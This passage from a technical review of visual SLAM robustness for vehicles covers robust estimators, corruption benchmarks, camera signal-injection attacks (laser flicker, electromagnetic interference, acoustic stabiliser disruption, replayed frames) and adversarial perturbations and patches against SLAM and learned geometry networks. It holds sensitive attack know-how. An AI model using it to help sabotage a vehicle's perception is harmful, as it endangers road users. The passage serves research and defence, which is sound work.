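All these methods define the right answer as the pose or map with the lowest robust cost or the most support. That definition works when false measurements disagree with one another. If 60 per cent of the matches are false and share a motion, the false pose has the lowest cost. GNC starts from the mean, which is already closer to the false group, and converges there. A certifiable estimator returns the same false pose with a valid certificate, because the certificate shows only that the pose minimises the cost function, not that it matches the car's true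 position and orientation. The figure of 70 to 80 per cent for GNC therefore does not apply to false matches that agree.

False measurements that agree with each other can be accepted without being a majority if they are also plausible. If the false loop on the 100-metre street is wrong by only 1 metre, and the solver uses truncated least squares with a threshold of three standard deviations, rejecting one false link adds 9 units to the objective and accepting it adds 20, so the solver rejects it. Three false links that agree add 27 if rejected and about 23 if accepted, so the solver accepts all three, although a hundred odometry links contradict them. Consecutive keyframes of the same misleading scene easily produce three such links. ORB-SLAM's original rule, which requires three consistent candidates in a row, has the same limitation because the candidates are not independent.

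MIT's *Robust Outliers Rejection* describes a method by Lajoie and colleagues that models this dependence directly. The variables that mark outliers influence each other, so evidence against one loop also counts against related ones. The method needs no starting guess and provides a bound on how far its solution's objective value is from the minimum. It should help when at least one loop in a false group is clearly wrong. When all of them are equally plausible, as in the example, connecting their variables gives the solver no new evidence.

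Robust functions also do little about shifts smaller than the noise they tolerate. In the drift example, where 30 per cent of the matches move by 2 pixels, truncated least squares with the 2.45-pixel limit leaves the full 0.6-pixel error. A Geman-McClure function with the same limit reduces the error to about 0.35 pixels, which still produces half a metre of drift over 50 uncorrected frames. A stricter limit would remove more false matches, but it would also discard true ones in every ordinary frame, which on a dark or featureless road brings the system closer to losing tracking.

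## Tests with degraded, missing and injected frames

The algebra describes how false matches affect the solver. Rain, blur, noise and lost frames change which matches the software finds in the first place, so researchers measure their effect by experiment. They take a recorded or simulated drive with a known path, alter the images, run the same SLAM program on the original and altered versions, and compare the errors. Because the true path is the same, a change in the error comes from the altered images or from the program's own variation between runs.

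### The benchmarks since 2024

In *Customizable Perturbation Synthesis for Robust SLAM Benchmarking* (2024), Xu, Zhang and colleagues listed 16 ways to corrupt a colour image, grouped into noise, blur, weather and post-processing. They also included four ways to corrupt a depth image, three disturbances of the camera's motion, and a time offset between sensors. Most of the image corruptions follow simple formulas. For example, impulse noise sets each pixel to an extreme value with a fixed probability, and fog blends the whole image with a uniform grey. They used static indoor scenes and applied one corruption at a time to isolate its effect.

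*From Perfect to Noisy World Simulation* (2024), by the same group, introduces the Noisy-Replica benchmark, which contains 124 corrupted settings of eight simulated rooms and offices. The group tested ORB-SLAM3 and five neural systems on the benchmark. The neural systems store the scene in a trained network or as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the work under the name Robust-Ego3D, again with 124 settings.

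Real fog on a road hides distant things first, so uniform grey is a poor model of it. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, therefore calculate fog from each pixel's depth. A surface at depth d keeps a fraction exp(−3.912·d/V) of its contrast, where V is the visibility in metres. They also state severity in physical units, such as millimetres of rain per hour, so readers can compare a test with a weather report.

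In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) made 115 corrupted versions of KITTI recording 00, a long urban drive. They compared the results with real drives in rain, winter and evening light from the 4Seasons dataset.

| Benchmark | Recordings | Systems | Severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-Replica and Robust-Ego3D | 8 simulated indoor scenes, 2,000 frames each | ORB-SLAM3 and 5 neural systems | Usually 3 levels, constant or changing from frame to frame |
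| Hefny and colleagues | 200 frames of KITTI 07, one indoor recording from a hand-held camera (TUM), 500 frames from a small drone (EuRoC) | 7, including ORB-SLAM3, MASt3R-SLAM and VGGT-SLAM | 4 levels, mostly in physical units |
| Thomas and colleagues | KITTI 00, plus 4 real drives | ORB-SLAM2, DPVO, DROID-SLAM, each with one camera | 5 levels of 23 corruptions |

### Where ORB-SLAM loses the track

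Noisy-Replica gives the most detailed figures for tracking loss. The table shows ORB-SLAM3's pose-tracking success rate (%), averaged over three severity levels, eight scenes and three runs.

| Corruption, constant over the recording | One camera | Colour and depth camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 96 |
| Brighter image | 92 | 97 |
| JPEG compression | 71 | 82 |
| Gaussian blur | 38 | 62 |
| Lower contrast | 32 | 41 |
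| Fog | 23 | 28 |
| Motion blur | 6 | 62 |
| Gaussian noise | 6 | 39 |
| Snow | 0 | 8 |

Uniformly brightening the image did no harm, as the design of ORB descriptors suggests, since they record only which of two pixels is brighter. Noise reverses many of these comparisons at random. Snow hides real corners and adds false ones that change position from frame to frame. Corruption that varied in strength between frames was usually worse than constant corruption. With varying contrast loss, the success rate fell to zero with a single camera and to 0.3 per cent with depth data.

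Thomas and colleagues tested ORB-SLAM2 on corrupted versions of the KITTI 00 driving sequence, and it returned a usable path in 62 of 101 attempts. It returned none under Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow at any severity they recorded. They ran each condition once, so the total is more informative than any single result.

Hefny and colleagues searched for the point at which tracking fails. Their program tests the mildest and most severe settings, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the nearest pass and failure. A run fails if the ATE exceeds 1.5 metres. For ORB-SLAM3 with stereo cameras on KITTI 07, converted to night and fog, the ATE was 0.30 metres at 24 metres' visibility and 28.3 metres at 21 metres' visibility. The image changes little between the two, since under their fog formula a surface 10 metres away keeps 20 per cent of its contrast at 24 metres' visibility and 16 per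 cent at 21 metres. The abrupt rise in error therefore comes from the software, which works until too few corners pass its detection threshold.

The bisection search assumes that error rises with severity, so it can miss a second range of failure when error does not. Thomas and colleagues found that DROID-SLAM's error under simulated rain fell from 111.9 metres at the mildest level to 87.9 metres at the most severe. They attribute this to changes in which parts of the image remain usable.

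Rain alone did little harm to ORB-SLAM3 with stereo cameras. At 200 millimetres per hour, the most severe setting, it raised the error on the 200 KITTI frames from 13 to 17 centimetres. Rain with motion blur raised it to 36 centimetres. Combinations of effects were usually worse than single effects. On Noisy-Replica, however, adding JPEG compression to snow, motion blur and noise reduced the error of GO-SLAM, a neural system, from 19.6 to 12.7 centimetres. This may be because compression smooths away some of the noise.

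### Learned systems under the same corruptions

Learned systems rarely lose track. DROID-SLAM uses a trained network to match whole images densely and repeatedly refines all poses together. DPVO tracks a sparse set of learned patches and has no loop closure. In tests by Thomas and colleagues, both returned a path in every corrupted run, but under simulated rain, fog and low light the error of the aligned path often exceeded 100 metres on a route that spans about 500 metres.

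Some of that drift also occurs without corruption. On the eleven clean KITTI recordings, the median error was 64.9 metres for DPVO and 82.0 metres for DROID-SLAM, compared with 8.2 metres for ORB-SLAM2. All three used one camera, so they all drift in scale, but loop closure corrects much of this for ORB-SLAM2. When ORB-SLAM2 finds enough corners, it is far more accurate than either learned system on these roads.

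The ranking of the two learned systems depended on how the images were corrupted. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 tests with simple image filters, while DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 tests that used scene depth or physical models. Real drives gave the same ranking as the more elaborate simulations for rain and winter. In rain, DROID-SLAM's error was lower by 16.4 metres on the real drive and by 18.0 metres in simulation. For evening light, DROID-SLAM's error was 5.5 metres lower under a simulated change in brightness and contrast, but DPVO's was 10.9 metres lower on the real drive. Thomas and colleagues point out that a global change in brightness leaves out headlights, automatic exposure and uneven lighting. Results for darkness and glare are therefore the least reliable in these benchmarks.

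Hefny and colleagues compared the features on their own. With ORB, the average track on KITTI stayed near 8 frames up to 50 millimetres of rain per hour, but matching failed completely at 200 millimetres. SuperPoint, a trained detector and descriptor, still tracked features for 5.2 frames at that level, down from 7.9 in clear weather. On heavily compressed video, ORB failed again, while SuperPoint lost only 4 per cent of its track length.

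The feature test does not predict how a whole SLAM system performs. ORB-SLAM3 completed runs under the same severe rain and severe compression with errors of 17 and 8 centimetres respectively, probably because it has parts that the feature-test program lacked, such as an adjustable detection threshold and a map. A better feature may therefore improve a full system by less than the feature test suggests.

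The neural systems in Noisy-Replica seem sturdier still, but their tests with constant image corruptions used perfect depth images. CO-SLAM, which uses a depth camera, had an error of 9.0 millimetres on clean images and at most 12.5 millimetres under any of the 16 corruptions. With noise in the depth, its error rose to 58 centimetres, and three of the other four systems reached a metre or more. A car at night has no such clean source of depth unless it carries LiDAR. Hefny and colleagues ran ORB-SLAM3 with stereo cameras on KITTI and its two learned competitors with one camera, so the resulting ranking reflects the sensors as well as the methods.

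### Visible failure and silent error

When a SLAM system loses tracking, the rest of the car can detect the failure and switch to another sensor or slow down, but it gets no such warning when the system continues with a wrong pose. The average absolute trajectory error (ATE) may not distinguish these two failures. Noisy-Replica counts a failed run as an error of 1.0 metre, so an average of 0.9 metres could mean that most runs failed or that all of them drifted by 0.9 metres.

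Its tables also report relative pose error, which compares the motion over short steps rather than the whole path and can separate failed runs from runs that returned a wrong path. Failed runs again count as 1.0. When images were pixelated, ORB-SLAM3 with a depth camera had an average relative error of 0.03 with very little spread, so none of the runs can have failed. But its ATE was 0.70 metres, compared with 0.08 on clean images. The system tracked the camera for only part of the recording and returned a path that was smooth over short steps but wrong overall. By contrast, impulse noise with a single camera gave an ATE of exactly 1.0 with no spread and a success rate of zero, so every run was recorded as a failure.

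On the highway in KITTI 01, the 2015 version of ORB-SLAM lost tracking. In clean runs by Thomas and colleagues, ORB-SLAM2 returned a path for the same road that was wrong by 518 metres. They count a run as valid if its path can be compared with the true path, so at most 62 of their runs were useful.

| Corruption | ORB-SLAM2 and ORB-SLAM3 | DPVO and DROID-SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, snow | Mostly open failure | A path, often with large drift |
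| Pixelated images, with a depth camera | A path with a large error | No comparable test |
| Night with fog, stereo | A path wrong by tens of metres at 20 metres' visibility, open failure at 10 | No comparable test |
| Simulated rain, KITTI 00, one camera | A usable path in some runs | Always a path, with errors around 90 to 130 metres |

Internal signals might reveal some of the silent cases. In Noisy-Replica, SplaTAM-S rendered worse images from its map when its path was wrong, and rendering error correlated strongly with path error when the camera moved faster. DPVO and DROID-SLAM calculate a confidence for each match, but training does not calibrate it against the error of the final path. The algebra for matches that agree implies that the optimiser can settle on a smooth but wrong path with small residuals if a corruption biases all matches in the same way.

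### Dropped, late and unsynchronised frames

A missing frame affects the software like a sudden jump in the camera's position. *FDMO* (2018), a study of visual odometry, makes this point about robots that send video over a network to a remote computer. After one lost frame at 50 km/h, a car has moved 2.8 metres instead of the 1.4 that ORB-SLAM predicts at KITTI's frame rate. With a focal length of 718 pixels, a point 20 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side then lies 16 pixels from where the software searches for it. For a point 10 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side, the error is 80 pixels. Near points carry most of the information about distance travelled, and the search misses them first.

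If the camera loses every second frame, the jumps between images are regular and the constant-velocity prediction adapts, but each irregular loss makes the prediction wrong. Noisy-Replica tested regular loss by keeping one frame in two, four or eight. At one in eight, ORB-SLAM3 with one camera still had a success rate of 84 per cent and an error of 2.3 centimetres. Nice-SLAM and SplaTAM-S failed at one in four.

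Hefny and colleagues dropped frames at random from the drone recording. With half of them missing, ORB-SLAM3's error rose from 7.2 to 9.9 centimetres. Photo-SLAM, a system that combines ORB features with a rendered map, still worked with 45 per cent missing and failed with 47. Both recordings are indoors, where the camera moves a few centimetres between frames. SLAM in a car on a highway should tolerate much less frame loss, because even complete recordings there give few views of each near point.

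Late frames make the position estimate lag behind the car without changing the shape of the estimated path. If a lone camera delivers every frame half a second late, a car travelling at 14 m/s is already 7 metres past its estimated position. On a straight road at constant speed, the alignment step in the ATE removes this error, so an open-loop test would show no effect from a delay that could matter a great deal to a steering controller.

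A delay does more harm when the software combines several sensors. *FREE-LIVO* (2026) reports tests of systems that fuse a camera with LiDAR and inertial sensors, with camera data arriving 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds late. LVI-SAM's error grew, but R3LIVE and FAST-LIVO2 showed no consistent trend, possibly because LiDAR and inertial data constrained the estimated path regardless of the camera data. A small path error in a fused system is therefore weak evidence that its camera part works.

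Much smaller timing offsets matter between a camera and an inertial sensor. *DeepVIO* (2019) found that a learned system was more accurate than a classical one, VINS, when the inertial timestamps had random 20-millisecond errors. A car turning at 30 degrees per second rotates 0.6 degrees in 20 milliseconds. This moves distant points in the image by 7.5 pixels, three times ORB-SLAM's usual outlier limit.

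The two cameras of a stereo rig also have to expose at the same time. If the right camera of a KITTI-type rig is 10 milliseconds late in the same turn, every point in its image shifts by almost 4 pixels. A point 20 metres away should shift by 19 pixels between the two cameras, so its calculated depth is wrong by roughly a fifth. The benchmarks above do not include this fault. The nearest test is in Noisy-Replica, which offsets the colour images from the depth images. With an offset of 20 frames, ORB-SLAM3's success rate stayed at 95 per cent and its error did not grow, while GO-SLAM's error rose from 0.5 to 6.5 centimetres and Nice-SLAM's from 1.5 to 52 centimetres. The camera in those rooms moves slowly, so an offset of a few frames changes little in the view.

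### Light against a rolling shutter

Weather, worn cables and attackers who interfere with the camera hardware can all damage frames. Most cheap image sensors read the image row by row, a design known as a rolling shutter. A light that flashes during the readout brightens only the rows collecting light at that moment, which leaves horizontal bands in the image. Dimmable LED lamps cause such bands by accident.

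Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, aimed a flickering laser at eight cameras. It produced bands in all seven with a rolling shutter and none in the one with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once. The seven were webcams, home and surveillance cameras and a phone, not car cameras. The height of a band in rows is roughly

N ≈ (exposure time + flash time) / (time between successive rows)

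One surveillance camera had a row interval of 18.5 microseconds. Outdoors, it set its exposure to about 32 microseconds in sun and 200 under cloud, so even a very short flash covers about 2 rows in sun and 11 under cloud. In dim light, the sensor also collects more of the injected light, so the attacker needs less of it.

The attacker needs a line of sight to the camera but cannot see its video, and so cannot choose which rows of the image the laser bands cover. Köhler and colleagues recorded bands in a closed, dark set-up and laid them over driving and surveillance videos, about 7 million frames in all. In the strongest setting, the object detector SSD missed up to 90 per cent of the objects it had found in the clean frames, and Faster R-CNN missed up to 65 per cent. This method measures how the bands affect the software, but not from what distance a laser could produce them on a moving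 car in daylight.

### Electromagnetic interference and sound

Pixel values travel from the sensor to the processor as small voltages, and radio waves can induce false voltages in the same conductors. According to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026), the effect depends on the frequency, power and duration of the signal, the distance, and the angle of the antenna. The attacker does not need line of sight. But *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) explains that an attacker without access to the camera's output cannot synchronise the signal with the readout, which limits how faithfully a chosen picture can appear in the image.

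*GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attack on the transmission stage. It produced coloured strips in the images of eight commercial cameras from up to 30 centimetres away, and a single strip could hide, create or alter objects in a detector's output. *Anti-ESIA* (2024) describes lost pixels and colour strips, and warns that they could stop a car from detecting an obstacle ahead. The main objection is the short range, because an attacker would have to place equipment on or very near the car, or use far more power than in these tests. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) simulates similar stripes in software and tests them against a program that tracks other road users from frame to frame.

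Sound can blur a camera's images by disrupting its image stabiliser, which uses a motion sensor to move the lens or the image against hand tremor. Sound at the sensor's resonant frequency causes false motion readings, and the stabiliser blurs an otherwise steady picture by correcting for them. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to hide, create and alter objects in the output of four academic object detectors and the detector in Apollo, an open driving system. The attack requires such a stabiliser, which is common in phones but less so in fixed car cameras.

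### Replayed and replaced frames

An intruder on the data link does not have to disturb the sensor. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* that many consumer drones send video without encryption. They also report that researchers have taken over weakly protected drone links, but those researchers injected control commands, not images. A false video feed affects SLAM only if the computer that estimates the pose receives its images over that link. If that computer is on board, as in a car, the intruder has to gain access to the internal cabling or the software.

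An intruder who repeats one frame causes the same error as a frozen camera. After one second at 50 km/h, the estimated position is 14 metres behind the car. When fresh frames return, the view has jumped by ten frames' worth of motion and tracking will often fail, but the position error has already built up by then without any visible failure.

A replay of an earlier drive along the same street is harder to detect. Its matches all link real places correctly, so RANSAC and robust cost functions have nothing to reject, and loop closure may confirm the position from the earlier drive. Wheel speed or inertial measurements can reveal the replay unless the car moved the same way in both drives. Authentication of camera data, covered in the section on defences, addresses the problem before frames reach the SLAM system.

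After blank frames, a system can also keep producing estimates that are wrong. *U-ARE-ME* (2024) describes a method that estimates camera rotation from the right angles of buildings. After three black frames in a row, the version that treats each frame separately switched to an orientation that fitted the walls equally well but disagreed with its earlier estimates. Joint optimisation over several frames prevented this. The method estimates only rotation, but a SLAM system faces the same risk when it restarts in a place with repeated structure.

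### How far the benchmarks apply to hardware attacks

The hardware studies above tested object detectors and trackers, not SLAM systems, so their success rates do not apply to SLAM. A detector fails when it misses one pedestrian, but SLAM can lose many keypoints and still estimate the camera's pose from the rest. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that a successful attack on one component does not necessarily harm the whole vehicle. The benchmarks are a rough substitute for hardware tests on SLAM.

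| Artefact | Nearest tested corruption | Result for ORB-SLAM | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands from flickering light | Cracked lens, a fixed pattern in every frame | Error on the hand-held indoor recording rose from 1.0 to 17.1 cm | Bands can scroll through the image |
| Strips from electromagnetic interference | Impulse noise | No usable path on KITTI 00 | Noise covers the whole frame, strips only part |
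| Blur from a disturbed stabiliser | Motion blur | Success rate of 6 per cent with one camera, 62 with depth | A stabiliser can also shift a sharp image |
| Frozen or replayed frames | Randomly dropped frames | Error rose by 36 per cent with half missing | Dropped frames add no false information |

The comparison is best for blur, which removes corners in much the same way whatever its cause and is likely to result in tracking loss. It is weaker for bands. A straight band edge seldom passes the FAST corner test, since only about half of the pixels around a point on it are brighter, but where the edge crosses a lamp post or a window frame, it creates a corner that moves with the band. If the light flickers in step with the camera, these corners stay at the same height in the image, as they would with a cracked lens. If it is slightly out of step, they all move up or down together, and robust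 estimators handle this kind of shared error worst. None of the benchmarks above includes flicker that is slightly out of step with the camera.

Electromagnetic interference that corrupts strips of the image leaves most of the frame intact, so full-frame impulse noise probably overstates the loss of matches, but it may understate the risk of false rotation. If the interference deletes rows and the rows below move up to fill the gap, every keypoint in the lower part of the image shifts by the same amount. A loss of 10 rows would shift those keypoints as much as a 0.8 degree change in pitch. A stabiliser that moves a sharp image 10 pixels sideways would shift all the keypoints equally, so the software would report a false turn of 0.8 degrees with no outliers to reveal the error. The error would reverse when the image moved back, unless new map points had already absorbed it.

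Researchers could test much of this with existing tools. Köhler and colleagues published their code, and applying the same overlays to KITTI recordings would show how ORB-SLAM3 responds to stationary and scrolling bands. A useful test would run each setting several times and report the share of frames tracked separately from the error, because for a car with other sensors, losing track is less dangerous than an unnoticed shift in its estimated position.

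## Tests with computed changes to the image

Fog and noise change an image in the same way regardless of the software that processes it. An attacker who can calculate how the software responds to each pixel can cause similar errors with a smaller change, called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers compute a perturbation, add it to recorded or simulated images, and measure its effect on keypoints, matches or the estimated path.

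### How a gradient picks the change

The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A loss J measures how wrong a network's output is for an image x, and the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss grows as each pixel value rises. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, ε = 0.05 shifts each value by about 13 on the 0–255 brightness scale. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the shift in smaller steps and keeps the total change within ε.

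A computed change to an image can affect a network's output far more than a random change of the same size. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, all with weights of size w. FGSM changes each pixel by ε and shifts the output by n·ε·w, because every contribution has the same sign. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is √n·ε·w. For a region of 100 by 100 pixels, the ratio is 100 to 1. Real networks are not linear, so the advantage varies, and a test needs random noise of equal size as a control to show whether using the gradient made the perturbation more harmful.

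Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, which makes this a white-box attack. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but can compute the change on a different network and hope it also works on the target.

### Hand-made and learned features

ORB's gradient is zero almost everywhere, and so of little use to an attacker, because each descriptor bit compares two pixels and a tiny change either leaves the bit alone or flips it. But the comparison pattern is public, so an attacker can work out which pixels to change. At ε = 0.05, an attacker can move two pixels 13 brightness steps in opposite directions and reverse any comparison with a difference below 26 steps. ORB-SLAM2 blurs the image before computing descriptors, which shrinks independent random changes of 13 steps to about 2, but a designed change with the same sign across the blurred area is almost unchanged.

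An attacker can also replace the steps that have no gradient with smooth approximations that do. *A survey on Kornia* (2020), which describes an image-processing library built this way, demonstrates this on matching with SIFT, a hand-designed method older than ORB. Its example starts with two images that do not match and alters them until the software finds matches that fit a homography (the transformation between two views of a flat surface) chosen in advance. RANSAC accepts matches that agree in this way.

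An attacker can compute gradients directly through a learned detector. SuperPoint, for example, assigns each block of 8 by 8 pixels to one of 64 keypoint positions or to "no keypoint", so attacks developed for image classifiers also apply. Learned matchers may add another weakness. LightGlue, for example, considers all keypoints in both images together, so false keypoints could disturb the matching of true ones. Wang reports that LightGlue's predecessor SuperGlue, trained on SuperPoint, fails when given descriptors from another detector, which suggests that such matchers tolerate only limited changes in their input.

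How a system uses the matcher can also make it more vulnerable. *Deep Learning-Powered Visual SLAM Aimed at Assisting Visually Impaired Navigation* (2025) presents SELM-SLAM3, a version of ORB-SLAM3 that matches with LightGlue and drops the search window around each predicted position. The window keeps false matches close to the correct position, so without it the network must reject false matches from anywhere in the image. None of the attacks described below targets LightGlue or LoFTR, a network that matches images without a separate keypoint detector, so these weaknesses are still inferred from the design.

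### GCN-SLAM on indoor recordings

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked GCN-SLAM, which combines a trained keypoint detector, GCNv2, with the tracking and mapping of ORB-SLAM2. They used five indoor colour and depth recordings from the TUM dataset. They assumed no knowledge of GCNv2 and computed FGSM perturbations on InceptionResNetV2, a network trained to name the object in a photograph. The perturbations therefore increase that network's classification error, which has no direct connection to keypoints.

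Each cell gives the ATE and the share of frames for which the system found no pose.

| Recording | Clean | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 | 0.21 m, 0% | 0.30 m, 75.7% | 0.39 m, 75.8% | 0.72 m, 76.6% |
| fr1_floor | 0.33 m, 14.0% | 0.35 m, 14.7% | 0.47 m, 26.8% | 0.67 m, 45.2% |
| fr1_desk | 0.02 m, 0% | 0.03 m, 0% | 0.04 m, 0% | 0.14 m, 0% |
| fr1_desk2 | 0.04 m, 0.2% | 0.06 m, 0% | 0.07 m, 0.6% | 0.97 m, 96.0% |
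| fr1_room | 0.16 m, 0% | 0.52 m, 0% | 0.63 m, 38.5% | 0.67 m, 39.1% |

A sequence that loses more frames can have a smaller rise in ATE. At ε = 0.05, GCN-SLAM lost three quarters of the frames in fr1_360, but the ATE rose by only 9 centimetres. Gkeka and colleagues gave each lost frame the last known pose, which adds little to the ATE if the camera mostly turns on the spot. In fr1_room, the system found a pose for every frame at that setting, but the ATE more than tripled. A vehicle would notice the failure in fr1_360 because of the lost frames, but it would not notice the one in fr1_room.

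Perturbing only some frames was sometimes enough to disrupt SLAM. In one variant, Gkeka and colleagues altered a frame only if SLAM had taken longer than its running average to process the previous one, a sign that tracking was difficult. In fr1_room at ε = 0.10, this altered 39 per cent of the frames and produced an ATE of 0.61 metres, compared with 0.63 when they altered every frame. However, the attacker has to observe the processing time, so the attack is "black-box" only in a loose sense. Altering frames at a fixed rate gave inconsistent results. Altering every second or third frame severely disrupted fr1_desk2, but no reduced rate affected fr1_360 or fr1_floor.

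They also ran a test in which they altered only the rectangles where an object detector found something. In fr1_room these covered about a quarter of the pixels on average, and at ε = 0.05 the ATE was 0.50 metres. GCN-SLAM lost 37.4 per cent of the frames, although it had lost none when they altered the whole image at the same strength.

Gkeka and colleagues do not report a comparison with random noise of equal size, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributed. Perturbations from two other image classifiers, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, had very similar effects, as generic noise would. Generic noise could also act through the mechanism they propose, in which the perturbation creates clusters of noise in flat areas and scatters keypoints differently in each frame. When they used PGD to push every frame towards the same false label, the attack was weaker than with random labels, which also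 suggests that variation between frames causes much of the harm. Ordinary Gaussian noise already severely affects hand-made features, as the Noisy-Replica results for ORB-SLAM3 show.

The study did not run ORB-SLAM2 with its own ORB keypoints on the same altered images, so it doesn't show whether learned keypoints are more vulnerable. It also tested DXSLAM, another system with a learned detector. In fr1_360, DXSLAM's share of lost frames rose from 9.3 per cent on clean images to 95.7 per cent at ε = 0.05. In fr1_room, it lost 51.7 per cent of frames on clean images, but only 15.8 per cent at ε = 0.05 and then 97.0 per cent at 0.10. GCN-SLAM's results were also erratic in fr1_desk2 when only the object rectangles changed, with 91.9 per cent of frames lost at ε = 0.005 and none at 0.05. The tables give only one figure per setting, and results that vary this much need repeated runs.

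Perturbing the depth images did far more damage. GCN-SLAM failed to estimate a pose for a single frame, whether or not the colour images were also perturbed. Depth errors shift the map points directly, without passing through matching. Gkeka and colleagues do not give the size of the depth change in metres. TUM stores depth in 16 bits with 5,000 steps per metre, so 5 per cent of the full range would be 66 centimetres, a large error in a room. A car with stereo cameras has no depth image that an attacker could alter in this way.

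### Patches that force a false match

A patch changes only one area of the image, but the attacker can alter that area completely. In *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, Pao, Lai and Lin (2024) put two patches in the same scene to make SuperPoint match one with the other. They shaped the second patch so that it looks the same from the second viewpoint as the first patch does from the first viewpoint. A successful attack therefore creates a false match and prevents the correct one.

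They pasted the patches into 59 scenes from HPatches, a set of images of flat surfaces from several viewpoints. They then matched keypoints, fitted a homography with RANSAC, and checked how often it placed the image corners within 5 pixels of their true positions. The table gives results for patches 128 pixels wide.

| Patch | First patch's keypoints matched to the other patch | Corners correct |
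|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% |
| Chessboard | 64% | 44% |
| Computed to produce keypoints at a chosen position | 52% | 58% |
| Computed to produce keypoints anywhere | 71% | 56% |
| Computed, starting from a chessboard | 83% | 38% |

The plain chessboard did more damage than either patch computed from scratch. SuperPoint's pre-training uses synthetic shapes similar to a chessboard, and each point where the board's squares meet makes a strong corner. The patches computed from scratch hid as much of the scene as the chessboard did and barely changed the score, so they also serve as a partial control for the effect of blocking the view.

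The pattern's size affected the score more than its design. A 256-pixel chessboard cut the score to 15 per cent, and a 64-pixel one left it at 57. When Pao and colleagues shrank the 256-pixel pattern to fit a 128-pixel area, the score returned to 60 per cent. When they enlarged the 64-pixel pattern to fill the same area, it returned to 59. A pattern on a wall doubles in apparent size as a car drives from 40 metres away to 20, which takes 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h, so a pattern tuned to a single scale would work only briefly.

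The best computed patch and the chessboard each lowered SIFT's score from 66 to 59 per cent. SuperPoint's score fell further, but Pao and colleagues had not designed either pattern for SIFT. Their matcher searched the whole image, whereas ORB-SLAM's frame-to-frame search would seldom reach from one patch to another several metres away. In a SLAM system, such a pair of patches would therefore threaten relocalisation and loop closure more than ordinary tracking.

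### A learned odometry model

Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, attacked TartanVO, a network that estimates camera motion from two consecutive images. Using full access to its weights, they optimised a patch over 100 steps of PGD to maximise the distance between the estimated and true positions at the end of a path. They also gave TartanVO the true length of each movement because, they argued, a vehicle can estimate it from its speed.

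In the simulated tests, a drone flew at 5 metres per second towards a building. On the building's side was a patch 30 metres square, the size of a large advertising board. For the real tests, Nemcovsky and colleagues flew a small drone indoors towards a screen and used software to insert the patch into the recorded images. The table gives the position error as a percentage of the distance flown. The values for clean images are calculated from the ratios in their paper.

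| Test | Share of image covered | Distance | Clean | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, a patch for each path | 22% | 10 m | 26% | 103% |
| Simulated, one patch for all known paths | 22% | 10 m | 26% | 80% |
| Simulated, unseen paths | 22% | 10 m | 26% | 61% |
| Simulated, unseen paths, smaller patch | 10% | 10 m | 26% | 48% |
| Simulated, unseen paths, smallest patch | 7.5% | 10 m | 26% | 31% |
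| Simulated, closed loop | about 22% at the start | 45 m | 63% | 71% |
| Real recordings, unseen paths | 9% | 1.56 m | 15% | 19% |

Unlike Gkeka and colleagues, they ran random controls. Random patches and pixel-shuffled copies of the best patch gave slightly lower errors than the clean scene. The damage therefore came from the patch's structure, and this is the clearest evidence that an optimised pattern can mislead a learned motion estimator.

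The effect shrinks under realistic conditions. On the real recordings, the patch added about 7 centimetres of error over a 1.5-metre flight. In the closed-loop test, the unpatched system was already off by about 28 metres after 45 metres, and the patch added less than 4 metres. TartanVO has no map or loop closure, so the result transfers poorly to a full SLAM system.

### Networks that predict the whole geometry

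VGGT takes many images at once and predicts camera poses, depth and 3D points together. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to perturb every view in one pass. It was trained to pull VGGT's 3D points together at the origin. Judging by the reported image quality, the final version changes the images by roughly 8 of 255 brightness steps on average.

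With eight views of everyday objects, the distance between the 3D points from clean and altered images was 0.67 for Gaussian noise, 1.96 for projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps per scene, and 2.01 for the paper's generator. Noise alone produced about a third of the shift that PGD did, and the gradient added the rest. A single fixed pattern for all scenes moved the points no farther than noise did. The generator took 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene, while PGD took 25 to 200 seconds.

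The training target involved only the 3D points, but camera poses also degraded because VGGT computes all its outputs from shared internal features. Song and colleagues did not test a full SLAM system such as VGGT-SLAM. Such a test would need to report scale separately, because the alignment step in the ATE would hide a uniform shrinking of the scene.

*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) points out that VGGT provides a confidence for each pixel's geometry but none for the camera poses. A system built on VGGT therefore gets no direct warning when a pose is wrong.

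*PoInit-of-View* (2026) computes perturbations that make the image gradients around the same physical point disagree between views. This disrupts keypoint detection and matching, which corrupts the camera poses in offline 3D reconstruction. The method transferred between reconstruction systems and did more damage, as measured by image-quality scores, than an attack computed one view at a time. In SLAM, disagreement between views would more likely cause tracking loss, whereas the consistent perturbations of Song and colleagues could produce a smooth but wrong trajectory.

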